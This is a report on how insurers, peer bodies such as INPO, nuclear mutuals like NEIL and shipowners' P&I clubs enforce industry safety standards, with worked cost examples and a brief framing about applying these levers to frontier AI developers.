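# Insurance, accreditation and customer vetting as private enforcement of industry safety norms

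## Why industry safety bodies look for outside leverage

Private enforcement of safety norms means using ordinary commercial dealings to hold firms to safety standards that their own industry has written. An insurer may refuse to cover a plant with a poor inspection record, an oil company may decline to hire a tanker, or a railroad may turn back another railroad's defective car. These insurers, customers and network partners are counterparties, the other side of a firm's commercial contracts. Firms in the same industry also set safety standards, review one another and share lessons through organisations called peer bodies. Counterparties matter because a peer body can usually find out which member is careless but has little means of punishing it.

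Most of the history in this report comes from four cases. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a peer body, in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF) is an association through which oil companies share inspection reports on the tankers they hire. Protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs are insurers, owned jointly by shipowners, that cover the owners' liabilities to third parties. The Association of American Railroads writes the rules that a railcar must meet when it passes from one railroad to another. Companies that train the most capable AI models also have insurers, auditors, customers and cloud suppliers, and the older cases bear on whether any of these could enforce safety norms in the same way.

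### Shared reputation and free riding

After Three Mile Island, the heads of the American nuclear utilities came to believe that an accident at any one plant could put them all out of business. Taylor and Wolak (*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, 2012) quote Walter J. McCarthy Jr., chief executive of Detroit Edison, telling his fellow chief executives that each licensee (a company with a federal licence to run a reactor) "is a hostage of every other licensee". The attribution is uncertain, because Barnett and King (*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008) credit nearly the same words to the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), citing the same page of the same book, Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO. The idea was widely shared in any case. William Lee, then INPO's chairman, told the federal regulator in March 1980 that the utilities now understood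 their "interdependence" (meeting transcript, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980).

Firms in the same industry share a reputation, so one firm's accident can hurt its rivals, even though they might be expected to pick up its lost customers. Barnett and King argue that because these firms use similar processes and outsiders cannot see inside them, outsiders treat an accident at one as evidence about the rest. Governments also find it easier to penalise every firm. When US officials could not work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, they charged all chemical producers a clean-up fee.

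The evidence that one company's failure harms others in its industry comes mostly from share prices. Barnett and King cite an earlier study that found a drug recall by one company lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by about 1 percent, and another that found electric utility shares fell after Three Mile Island. Their own study took 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and measured how far the shares of other firms with chemical operations differed from their expected value over the following five days. The harm to these other firms grew after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Share prices show that investors expect trouble, but they can't easily show whether investors fear new regulation or a loss of trust.

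The shared interest is also stronger in some industries than in others. Taylor and Wolak point out that a country can replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity, so the threat of closing every reactor is credible. They think banks have had less reason to police each other partly because nobody can credibly threaten to close every bank.

A strong common interest in safety does not guarantee that every company will work towards it. In a hypothetical industry, forty companies store grain in silos, where dust can explode. Proper dust control costs a company $100,000 a year and lowers its yearly chance of an explosion by two percentage points. An explosion costs the company that has it $2 million. It also frightens farmers and town councils, which costs all forty companies, including that one, another $200,000 each.

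If all forty companies control their dust, each spends $100,000 a year and avoids an expected $200,000 in damage: $40,000 in direct damage (2% of $2 million) and $160,000 in shared damage (40 × 2% × $200,000). But a company's own dust control saves that company only $44,000 a year (2% of $2.2 million), so each company is $56,000 a year better off leaving dust control to the other thirty-nine.

A firm free rides when it enjoys the reputation or protection that other firms' safety spending creates without spending anything itself. Influential work by Mancur Olson and Garrett Hardin in the 1960s implied that free riding would prevent voluntary bodies from ever getting started. Elinor Ostrom later found fishing communities and users of forests and aquifers who had overcome this problem. According to Barnett and King's summary of her work, they succeeded where they could negotiate rules, observe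 each other and enforce compliance. Firms in an industry can usually negotiate rules and observe each other, but they tend to struggle with enforcement.

### What a peer body can do alone

INPO shows how far an industry safety body can take observation of its members. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) gives the fullest short account. It was written by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico and looked to nuclear power for a model. At that time, a team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every 24 months. A third of them were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from utilities other than the one under inspection. Each inspection took five to six weeks, two of them on site, and ended in a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives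 of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade, and a chief executive with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. In a passage that Taylor and Wolak take from Rees, one chief executive called an earlier form of this meeting "management by embarrassment" and thought it worked because people who have risen to the top of a utility hate to look bad in front of their peers.

Peer criticism alone did not work on every company. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began to report pervasive problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The company resisted through further inspections, letters and meetings. By the time INPO convened an industry panel, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already ordered the plant to shut. The panel condemned the senior management and attacked the company's recovery plan, which was meant to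 win permission to restart. The board eased the top executives into early retirement in 1988, more than three years after the first reports. Taylor and Wolak present the case as a demonstration of INPO's power, but they leave out the shutdown order, which *Changing Business as Usual* includes. It seems fair to say that peer criticism worked when a regulator controlled whether the plant could restart.

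Relying on embarrassment can also make inspectors less candid. INPO at first sent its plant evaluations to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and thought the inspectors were softening their criticism to spare the chief executives. INPO then sent each report only to the plant's owner, which let inspectors write bluntly but kept bad reports from outsiders who might have acted on them.

A safety body that depends on its members' consent will also be tempted to write rules that nearly all of them already meet. Peter Bradford, an NRC commissioner, warned INPO's founders in 1980 that industry groups sometimes protect "the lowest common denominator". Thirty years later, an industry representative used the same phrase to the drilling commission about the safety standards of the American Petroleum Institute, which was both the oil industry's main standard-setter and its main lobbyist. The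 Interior Department had been adopting those standards as federal regulations, so the government's own rules had the same weakness.

The remaining sanction is expulsion, which the American Chemistry Council, for example, can impose on its members. Expulsion hurts a company only if someone outside the association cares about membership. In the silo industry, an expelled company stops paying dues, keeps its $56,000 and goes on serving the same farmers. It also still benefits from whatever trust the other thirty-nine companies earn, because farmers cannot tell which companies belong. Meanwhile, the association loses the right to inspect the company most likely to have an explosion.

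Competitors also cannot simply agree on harsher penalties. If they jointly fine a rival or refuse to deal with it, they may look very much like a cartel. Barnett and King note that in many industries antitrust law forbids a central body from controlling and sanctioning its members.

### Government as the outside force

The state is the most obvious outsider with power. Andrew King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members with the coercive power of non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

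The drilling commission's *Changing Business as Usual* held that self-policing is an important supplement to government oversight but never a substitute for it, and gave two cautionary examples. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended it four years later as "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the housing market. American electric utilities opposed binding rules on toxic coal ash and followed their own voluntary action plan until 2008, when an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

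Neither programme, as the commission describes it, had anything like INPO's inspectors or grades. The two examples therefore show that a promise without inspections or grades fails, but not how a strong peer body would do with no regulator behind it. The commission's comparison of death rates is better evidence. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed this to differences in safety culture and regulation, which is plausible, but the figures alone cannot separate the effects of the two.

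But the commission did not think government could do the job alone either. Regulators cannot match private salaries and will probably never match the industry's expertise, whereas INPO pays its own staff at industry rates and borrows the rest. The commission therefore wanted an oil-industry safety institute, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, with a government regulator over both it and the companies. It added that requiring companies to report their audit scores to their boards and insurers could make them more accountable. An insurer can refuse to cover a company, even though it has no police powers.

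### Five parts of an arrangement with a counterparty

The arrangements in nuclear power, shipping, rail and chemicals differ a good deal in detail, but the same five parts are worth looking for in each. The silo industry can supply all of them:

1. **A standard.** The silo association rules that dust on any surface must stay under three millimetres.
2. **An inspector.** Twice a year an engineer who does not work for the company measures the dust.
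3. **A report.** The engineer sends the measurements to the company's fire insurer as well as to the company.
4. **A decision by a counterparty.** The insurer decides whether to renew the company's cover.
5. **A consequence.** A company that fails loses its cover, and its bank, which lends only against insured buildings, calls in the loan.

The lever here is insurance cover, which the firm needs and the insurer can refuse or charge more for. It fails if any of the five parts of the arrangement is missing. If the engineer reports only to the owner, as INPO's inspectors came to do, the insurer has to decide without the inspection results unless it gets them some other way. If another insurer will cover the silo without asking questions, the first insurer's refusal costs the company nothing. The penalty also has to be large enough. The company saves $56,000 a year by neglecting its dust, so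 a $10,000 penalty would leave free riding profitable even with all five parts in place.

### Insurance in plain words

In 1980 the American nuclear utilities were setting up their own insurer to pay for replacement electricity when an accident put a reactor out of action. Their draft terms, recorded in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, illustrate most of the basic insurance vocabulary. The premium, the price of the cover, was about $1.7 million per reactor per year. The utility would bear the cost of the first six months itself, which kept the premium down and worked as a deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays. The insurer would then pay $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for a second year, so the policy limit, the most it would ever pay, was about $156 million. Only accidents in the nuclear part of the plant counted,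 so turbine damage was an exclusion, a kind of loss that the policy does not cover.

Insurance creates two problems of its own, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard means that a firm takes less care once someone else bears part of its losses. If an insurer covers the whole $2 million cost of a silo explosion, dust control saves the company only its share of the reputational damage, $4,000 a year instead of $44,000. Adverse selection means that the riskiest firms tend to be the most eager to buy insurance. An insurer that cannot tell them from careful firms must charge everyone more, and the careful firms then leave. Inspection helps with both problems because an insurer that knows which firms keep their silos clean can charge those firms less.

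A fair discount does not stop free riding, however. Dust control saves the insurer $40,000 a year in expected claims. If the insurer passes all of that on as a lower premium, the company has the same incentive as it would with no insurance, and dust control still costs it $56,000 more than it saves. To close that gap, the insurer has to threaten to withdraw cover, and it needs some reason to care about damage it does not insure before it will do so.

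A mutual insurer may have a reason to protect its industry's reputation, because its policyholders own it and share its surplus and losses. If forty silo companies insure each other, the insurer's owners are the same companies whose reputation a careless member puts at risk. Most insurers, mutual or not, also buy reinsurance to cover losses too large to carry alone, and the reinsurer can set its own conditions. A mutual may also demand a retrospective premium, an extra payment from its members after a large loss. The nuclear utilities' new insurer was to have that right. The founders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had talked early on about using the insurance to give INPO "clout", though their lawyers saw antitrust problems with making membership a condition of cover. One founder told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission why he still wanted the link. He would be paying a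 premium, and would owe more after somebody else's accident, so he wanted to be sure "that my colleagues are just as good as I am".

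## What nuclear insurers require of a plant

The insurer that the utilities were planning in 1980 became Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that still covers American nuclear plants. NEIL pays for damage to the plant and for the cost of a long outage. Two other arrangements compensate members of the public harmed by an accident. All three give utilities a financial stake in safety, but NEIL's contracts are the clearest example of an insurer telling a utility how to look after its plant.

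### Three layers of cover

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, sells each plant its basic liability cover, which pays the public for injury, property damage and evacuees' living expenses. Large reactors must carry as much of this cover as ANI will sell. When ANI raised its maximum from $375 million to $450 million in January 2017, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised the legal requirement to match, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NRC Issues Final Rule to Increase Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability*. The figure rose again to $500 million in January 2024.

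The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, supplies the second layer. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress for the NRC, that the law was meant to guarantee money for victims and to limit the claims that might otherwise keep private companies out of nuclear power. If claims from an accident exceed the first layer, the owner of every large reactor in the country must pay a retrospective premium, whoever had the accident. Since the last inflation adjustment, in 2023, an owner can owe at most about $158 million per reactor for each accident, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. Roughly 95 reactors take part, so this layer could raise about $15 billion.

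NEIL provides the third layer, which covers the utility's own losses from physical damage, decontamination and interrupted power production. An NRC rule requires the owner of an operating plant to carry $1.06 billion of on-site property insurance so it can afford to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor. Owners of closed plants can ask to carry less. In 2022 the owner of Indian Point, a closed plant in New York, applied to carry $50 million, according to a Federal Register notice that InsuranceNewsNet reprinted.

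The NRC's rule gives NEIL much of its leverage, because a utility that lost its NEIL policy would have to get the required cover from one of few other insurers. In 2026 AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' finances, credited NEIL with an "exclusive leadership position" in American nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers is not a fully independent alternative, since it runs a pool that reinsures NEIL's property risks.

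### A year under a NEIL policy

Some of NEIL's contracts are public because utilities must report their property cover to the NRC. The operator of the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant near the Gulf of Mexico, has filed several. *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Hyde, 2007) contains the policies for 2006–07, and *Errata- Nuclear Insurance Protection* (Clark, 2015) contains those for 2014–15. The later contract is detailed enough to show what NEIL requires of a plant over a year.

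For the year beginning 1 April 2014, the premium for the plant's main property policy was $4,785,000. NEIL sets premiums using a manual of rating procedures, which its board can revise. The policy would pay up to $1.5 billion for a single accident, with a deductible of $2.5 million for most losses and up to $59 million after a windstorm, flood or earthquake. A utility that bears only $2.5 million of a possible $1.5 billion loss has an obvious moral hazard problem, which the rest of the contract partly addresses.

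INPO evaluates a plant every two years and sends its report only to the utility, but NEIL can still learn the grade. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, NEIL's staff may visit INPO's office at least once a year to look at the grades, though they cannot take copies. If INPO puts the plant in category 5, the worst, the utility must tell NEIL within seven days and pay an additional premium within 20 business days of NEIL's demand. This notice is a condition of the cover, so a utility that hid a 5 would risk NEIL refusing its claims.

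NEIL also sends both its own and outside nuclear engineers to inspect the plant, which it may do at any reasonable time. They compare the plant with NEIL's Loss Control Standards, a set of procedures and technical requirements. Some of these are "SHALL requirements", the minimum that property must meet to be insurable.

If the engineers find that the plant fails one of these minimum requirements, NEIL can notify the utility by letter that it is raising the premium, the deductible or both. The increases normally take effect on the 31st day after the letter. The utility can fix the fault, ask for a variance that would excuse it from the requirement, or refuse to comply and give up the relevant cover. NEIL postpones the increases while it considers a variance request. If it refuses the request, the increases apply from the original date, even if an accident has happened in the meantime. Once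 NEIL lifts the increases, it refunds the unused part of the extra premium.

NEIL can act faster when it finds a dangerous condition. Its representative can ask the utility to take the equipment out of service without delay. If the utility refuses, NEIL may suspend cover immediately, and may do so by email. The suspension can apply to the equipment and to any damage that repairing it would have prevented. The utility can claim for an accident during the suspension only if it can show that its refusal was unrelated to the damage.

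A utility that disputes NEIL's decision can ask for a hearing before five employees of other member utilities. This gives its peers a second chance to tell the utility it is wrong, now with money at stake. Their opinion is not binding, and an unresolved dispute goes to arbitration.

If the dispute continues, NEIL's board can cancel the policy on 60 days' notice. The utility would need another way to meet the NRC's $1.06 billion requirement, and it would still owe any retrospective premium NEIL charges for that policy year. NEIL can also suspend cover when the NRC orders a reactor to shut down or suspends its licence.

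Some of these powers were new. Under the 2006 policy, NEIL could ask a utility to correct a fault and suspend cover for any damage that followed from a refusal, but the inspection clause had no scale of extra premiums and deductibles. The change probably made the contract easier to enforce, because a surcharge is easier to impose than a suspension. Suspending cover is a drastic response to a modest fault, and a mutual's managers may hesitate to do it to one of the mutual's owners.

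The 2006 clause also covered the qualifications of the plant's staff and how they operated and maintained the plant. NEIL was therefore interested in management, which is INPO's main concern, as well as equipment.

### How far NEIL's cover depends on INPO

The evidence supports only weaker versions of two common claims, that a utility must belong to INPO to get insurance and that INPO's grades set the price.

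The 2006 and 2014 contracts contain the same clause on INPO membership. NEIL's cover ends automatically if INPO suspends or cancels a utility's membership and NEIL does not learn of it within five business days, from the utility or anyone else. Automatic cancellation therefore penalizes a utility for hiding its suspension or expulsion, and one that reports it promptly keeps its policy, at least for the moment.

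*Changing Business as Usual* describes a stricter arrangement, in which a utility that leaves INPO must formally and promptly notify NEIL and show how it will achieve an equivalent level of oversight. No utility had tried this by 2011. The drilling commission predicted that NEIL's board would "quickly discuss" removing the cover of any utility that did. That prediction is untested, but the board can cancel any policy on 60 days' notice without giving a reason.

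The duty to report a loss of membership may have been meant to avoid the antitrust problems that had worried the founders' lawyers, since it informs the board of an expulsion but leaves the decision to the board. Neither contract explains the clause, so this is a guess.

The link between grades and premiums is partly documented. Both contracts impose an additional premium on a plant in category 5, and neither mentions any other grade. This surcharge has had little chance to matter. According to the drilling commission, INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s, and a 5 leads to a shutdown, which concerns a utility more than its property premium does.

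The commission also reported that plants with top grades pay lower premiums. This is probably true, because NEIL sees the grades and could easily factor them into its rating manual. But the commission gave no amounts, and the policies refer to the manual without including its schedules, so the discount for moving from a 3 to a 1 could be trivial or large. The commission's conclusion that utilities have a "tremendous financial incentive" to follow INPO's recommendations therefore rests more on the threat of losing cover than on any known difference in price.

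The South Texas contracts also contain three sets of figures that show how the money at stake has changed. The earliest set is in NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* for 2001–02.

| Policy year | Annual premium | Retrospective multiple | Most that NEIL could call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | $1,323,600 | 5 | $6,618,000 |
| 2006–07 | $1,963,000 | 10 | $19,630,000 |
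| 2014–15 | $4,785,000 | 10 | $47,850,000 |

The premium more than doubled between the second contract and the third, but the limit tripled, from $500 million to $1.5 billion. The price per $1,000 of cover fell from about $3.93 to $3.19, so the larger premium does not indicate that NEIL had become harsher. The terms have probably changed since then. The insurance broker Aon's newsletter *U.S. Power Industry Update* (2018) listed a revision of NEIL's deductible credits.

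### The power to call ten years' premiums

The last column of the table comes from NEIL's right to demand a retrospective premium from its members. Each member can owe up to ten times its annual premium, so one that pays $10 million a year could owe another $100 million. NEIL's retrospective premium would pay for damage to members' plants. It is separate from the one under the Price-Anderson Act, which would compensate the public.

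NEIL would charge its members only as much as it needed to cover a shortfall. Suppose members pay a total of $200 million a year in premiums, and a serious accident leaves NEIL $400 million short. The board would charge each member twice its annual premium, so a member that pays $10 million a year would owe another $20 million, however well it ran its own plants.

A member with a poor inspection record would owe more, because under the 2014 policy NEIL divides a call in proportion to each member's premium, including any surcharge for breaking its standards. If a $1 million surcharge for a neglected repair had raised one member's premium from $10 million to $11 million, its share of the $400 million would be about $21.9 million. Neglecting the repair would have cost it about $1.9 million in addition to the surcharge. No member can owe more than the maximum in its contract.

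NEIL has never made such a call, according to AM Best's remarks in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*. Members must still have an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral in case it does. NEIL can also save money after a loss by suspending the distributions it pays to policyholders. AM Best placed NEIL's balance sheet in its strongest category in 2026, so an ordinary accident is unlikely to lead to a call.

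The call gives utilities more reason to care about each other's plants than about their own. In the example, the utility that had the accident pays the same $20 million as any other member of its size. Most of the cost of its carelessness falls on other members, just as most of the reputational damage from a silo explosion falls on other silo companies. But those other members own the insurer, and they have good reason to want its engineers to be strict.

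### Pricing liability cover

ANI can also adjust a plant's liability premium according to how safe the plant looks. It multiplies the base premium by an Engineering Rating Factor, which is based on an engineering assessment of the plant. In a hypothetical case, a factor of 0.9 would reduce a $1 million premium to $900,000, and a factor of 1.2 would raise it to $1.2 million. There is much less public evidence for the factor than for NEIL's penalties, and it would be unwise to assume that the factor has changed how utilities behave.

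The Industry Credit Rating Plan returns part of the liability premium to utilities when claims across the whole industry have been low. Arceneaux and colleagues tabulate the plan's premiums and refunds up to 2018. The plan has a free-rider problem, because a utility that spends heavily on safety shares any resulting refund with all the others. The Engineering Rating Factor avoids this problem by adjusting each plant's premium separately.

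### What moved Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom case offers a rough test of how much insurance contributed. Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO until the NRC shut the plant. In its first critical evaluation, INPO blamed managers for failing to enforce standards, head office for lack of support, and "long-standing company practices", according to Taylor and Wolak.

The shutdown order came in March 1987, more than two years after INPO's first reports. The drilling commission says INPO's concerns prompted the order, so INPO deserves some credit for it. The managers who took over in 1988 carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant's safety and reliability improved.

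Neither account mentions an insurer acting. NEIL may have acted quietly, but a rough comparison of costs suggests that it could not have done much with premiums alone. At the $2 million a week that the draft terms of 1980 allowed for replacement electricity, a one-year shutdown would cost about $104 million per reactor. Those terms covered only accidents, so if the regulator closed a plant, the utility would have paid the whole cost itself. The annual premium on South Texas's main property policy was under $5 million even in 2014, so doubling it would have added less than a twentieth of the cost of the shutdown.

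The regulator therefore applied most of the pressure, and the chief executives' panel directed that pressure by making clear that a restart plan from the existing managers would be unacceptable.

Insurance may still have had some influence on the executives who criticised Philadelphia Electric. Their companies could have had to help pay for an accident at Peach Bottom, through the Price-Anderson Act and their mutual insurer, which gave them a reason to be blunt. But they also feared that one more accident would close the whole industry, and that fear alone would have been reason enough.

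The industry's wider safety record does not show how much insurance contributed either. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell after Three Mile Island, with the largest falls at the plants that had been most at risk. They credit the standard operating procedures that INPO and the NRC promoted, the concentration of plants under fewer companies, state schemes that rewarded reliable output, and the arrival of wholesale electricity markets. James Ellis, INPO's chief executive, named five reasons for its success, starting with the involvement of chief executives. Neither list includes insurance. It could have helped INPO get its recommendations adopted, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other factors.

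### Capped liability

Critics have long objected that the Price-Anderson Act protects utilities from the cost of their own mistakes. If an accident did $10.5 billion of harm to the public and 100 reactors were in the scheme, ANI would pay the first $500 million and the reactors' owners would split the remaining $10 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A utility whose only reactor caused the accident would pay less than 1 percent of the damage, the same as a utility with one reactor a thousand miles away. Each owner's share is capped at about $158 million per reactor, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any harm beyond that.

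The charge also doesn't depend on how safe a plant is. After an accident at another utility's plant, a reactor rated 1 by INPO owes the same amount as one rated 4. On its own, the second layer gives a utility little financial reason to prevent harm to the public, although it gives every utility a reason to worry about the others' safety.

The objection is right about public liability, but a utility has more than that to lose. A serious accident would probably destroy the reactor, end its income and finish the managers' careers. NEIL would pay for much of the physical damage, up to its limit, but it would not restore the managers' jobs and could not protect the company from a decision to close other reactors. The liability cap does most harm where these private losses are small compared with the damage off site.

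Profit can also work against safety. Taylor and Wolak warn that utilities selling into wholesale markets may keep a reactor running despite a safety concern when electricity prices are high. Prices in the Texas market reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, while a nuclear plant spends about $15 to produce the same amount. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns nearly $3 million above its running costs in an hour. Two such hours would more than cover the South Texas Project's main property premium for 2014–15. Such prices are rare, but when they occur, no plausible surcharge would be large enough to make a plant shut its reactor, so an insurer that wanted it shut would have to threaten to withdraw the plant's cover.

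## How shipowners' liability clubs enforce ship standards

A ship that loses its liability insurance may be unable to trade, even if no regulator has ordered it to stop. Most large ships get this insurance from a protection and indemnity (P&I) club, a mutual insurer whose members are shipowners. Gard's *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover* lists the main liabilities: damaged cargo, pollution, death and injury, wreck removal, collisions, and damage to objects such as piers. A separate hull policy covers damage to the owner's ship.

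Twelve clubs, including Gard, belong to the International Group of P&I Clubs, through which they share large claims and buy reinsurance. They cover about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to the American Club's *International Group of P&I Associations*. Lloyd's List's *$750m pool deficit is spectre at renewal round feast* put the share at 85 percent at one annual renewal.

International law makes this cover hard to do without. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil in bulk must have a government certificate that it is insured against spills. Other conventions require similar certificates for fuel spills and wreck removal. The owner gets a certificate by showing the government a "blue card", the club's proof of cover. Ports can turn away a ship without a certificate, and charterers (the companies that hire ships) and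 banks that lend against ships usually want proof of insurance too. Some lawful insurers operate outside the Group. Lockton's *Non-IG Facilities*, a broker's list, includes several with strong credit ratings, but some limit the size of ship they cover. The threat of losing a Group club's cover is therefore probably greatest for large ships.

### Surveys, exclusions and refusals

Club rules normally require a ship to stay "in class" with a club-approved classification society, a private body that sets technical rules for ships and surveys them for compliance. Surveyors don't check everything, and West P&I's *Onboard repairs* calls the regular survey "a sampling process". Between surveys, the owner must report any damage that might put the ship in breach of the society's rules. An owner who hides a fault may therefore keep a clean certificate for some time.

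The clubs send their own surveyors to inspect ships. West P&I, one of the twelve clubs, requires a survey of any ship aged ten years or more before accepting it, according to its *Condition surveys*. It can also survey a ship it already insures at any time, and may do so after an accident, a detention by port inspectors or action by the country where the ship is registered. Members must report these events to the club.

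The club also chooses the surveyor, so an owner cannot satisfy it by picking a lenient one. Dunbar (2025), in *Vessel Condition Surveys*, reported that some of West's members had been hiring surveyors directly, often to check whether hatch covers kept out water. The club would not accept these surveys, and any restriction on cover would stay until it had arranged another survey.

If a ship fails its survey, the surveyor gives the master a list of faults. The club may then impose a defect warranty, which excludes any claim that arises directly or indirectly from a fault on the list. Under the procedure in the American Club's *Introduction to the Surveys and Technical Department*, the exclusion lasts until the ship passes.

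Suppose a bulk carrier has leaking hatch covers that would cost $60,000 to repair, and each year there is a 4 percent chance that seawater will ruin a $3 million cargo of grain. The expected loss is $120,000 a year. With full cover, the club bears most of that loss and the owner has little reason to pay for the repair. A defect warranty moves that loss back to the owner, who saves money by fixing the covers. The club would still pay if a sailor fell from a ladder, because the accident had nothing to do with the hatches.

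If an owner sails with the leak anyway, the club can reject the cargo claim and decline to renew the ship's cover when the policy year ends on 20 February. Lean (2004) explains that club rules require owners to maintain proper standards and exclude cover when they don't.

Rejecting claims is a less effective way to enforce standards when the claim is for an oil spill. The Civil Liability Convention lets victims claim directly from the insurer, which cannot use the owner's breach of the policy as a reason not to pay them. The main exception is a spill caused by the owner's wilful misconduct. A club may have to pay the victims and then try to recover the money from its own member, so it has good reason to find bad tankers before it insures them. Oil companies also inspect the tankers they hire.

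### How the clubs share a large claim

Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025) sets out how the clubs divide the cost of a claim in the year from February 2026:

| Part of the claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The ship's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs, through a pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mostly outside reinsurers |
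| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | A further reinsurance policy |

Above that, the clubs share the cost again and may have to bill their members, as The Swedish Club's *B.3 Reinsurance* explains. Cover for oil pollution stops at $1 billion, according to Marsh's *The Pooling Agreement*.

According to the American Club, each club's share of the part of a pooled claim between $10 million and $50 million depends on its tonnage, premiums and claims record. Between $50 million and $100 million, the ship's own club bears 7.5 percent and all the clubs share the rest according to tonnage.

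Suppose a fire on a container ship leads to an $80 million claim, and the ship's club has a one-tenth share of the pool by either formula. The club pays the first $10 million and a tenth of the next $40 million ($4 million). Of the last $30 million, it pays 7.5 percent ($2.25 million) plus a tenth of the remainder (about $2.8 million). In total, the club pays about $19 million. The other eleven clubs, which never agreed to insure the ship, pay about $61 million.

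Sums like these show up in the clubs' accounts. London P&I (2026) reported that claims and expenses came to 108 percent of premiums in 2025/26, partly because of its share of other clubs' earlier claims. The UK P&I Club called its contributions to the pool "significant" in its *Annual Report* and expressed concern about container ship accidents, including a sinking and a fire off India in 2025.

The pool gives each club a reason to worry about the others' members, but it also creates moral hazard. In the example, the club that accepted the ship bears less than a quarter of the loss. If it had skipped a survey to win the owner's business, it would have kept the whole premium and passed on most of the loss. This temptation is reduced, but not removed, because the club bears the first $10 million itself and the formula takes claims records into account.

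The price of the Group's reinsurance does little to enforce ship standards, because shipowners pay for it by the size and type of ship. In 2026/27 the rate for tankers carrying crude and other persistent oils is about 58 cents per gross ton, so an 80,000-ton tanker costs about $46,000 to reinsure whether it is sound or badly corroded. Any discount for good maintenance has to come from the club's own part of the premium.

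### Rules against undercutting

A club could try to grow by offering low premiums to owners with poor records and relying on the pool when their ships had serious accidents. Low premiums would also reduce the club's share of the pool's costs, which is calculated partly from premiums. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Annual Review 2014/15* warned that clubs could undermine trust in this way if they subsidised their rates with money from other business.

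The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023) limits this kind of competition. When an owner wants to move a ship to another club, the new club must first ask the old one for the owner's record and premium. If the owner won't consent to this disclosure, the new club may not insure the ship.

When a shipowner changes clubs, the new club may charge any premium that is not "unreasonably low" if the two sign a binding commitment by 30 September for cover starting the following February. After that date, the new club generally has to match the old club's quote, unless a committee drawn from the clubs finds that quote unreasonably high. In judging a premium, the committee considers the owner's past claims, the ship's type, crew, flag and trading pattern, and the cost of the pool and reinsurance.

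A club that breaks these rules loses the pool's protection for that ship for two years, and can use the Group's reinsurance only for the part of a loss above $150 million. If the burning container ship had been insured on those terms, its club would have paid the whole $80 million instead of $19 million. Few groups of competitors can impose such a severe penalty on themselves for undercutting.

The clubs needed the European Commission to tolerate this arrangement, and it exempted their agreement from competition law for ten years in 1985 and again in 1999. After the second exemption expired, the Commission reviewed the rules on quotations, commercial insurers' access to the clubs' reinsurance, and the payments that clubs may demand from owners who leave, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Review by the European Commission*. These payments, called release calls, cover an owner's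 share of any future bills for past years. The Commission announced in *Antitrust* (2012) that it had closed the case that year. Lloyd's List's *International Group moves to boost competition* notes that people still occasionally accuse the Group of acting as a cartel.

The agreement restricts prices more than admission. If the old club refuses to quote for a ship, the new club has no quote to match and can take the ship without losing the pool's protection, even if the owner has a bad history. The new club must still follow the other rules and obtain the owner's record, which prevents a careless owner from hiding that history.

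### Switching societies, and the evidence on safety

Owners can also shop around for a classification society. They pay for its surveys, so societies compete for the business of the owners whose ships they inspect. An owner whose society orders $2 million of steel repairs has a reason to look for one that will require less.

The leading societies try to prevent this through the International Association of Classification Societies. Under its rules, a member taking over a ship must get the previous society's records and make sure the owner completes overdue repairs before it issues a full certificate. Societies outside the association don't have to follow these rules, which is one reason clubs insist on approving a ship's society. Gulf News' *Sea Views* reported that a committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had suggested an international licensing system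 for classification societies, apparently because it did not think competition among them was keeping standards high enough.

Some people in the business have also doubted whether the clubs raise standards. Nigel Carden, deputy chairman of the club managers Thomas Miller P&I, asked whether the clubs' safety net might "support and subsidise" badly run ships. In the hatch-cover example, imposing the defect warranty pushes the owner to make repairs, but if the club never surveys the ship, it uses other members' premiums to pay for the spoiled grain.

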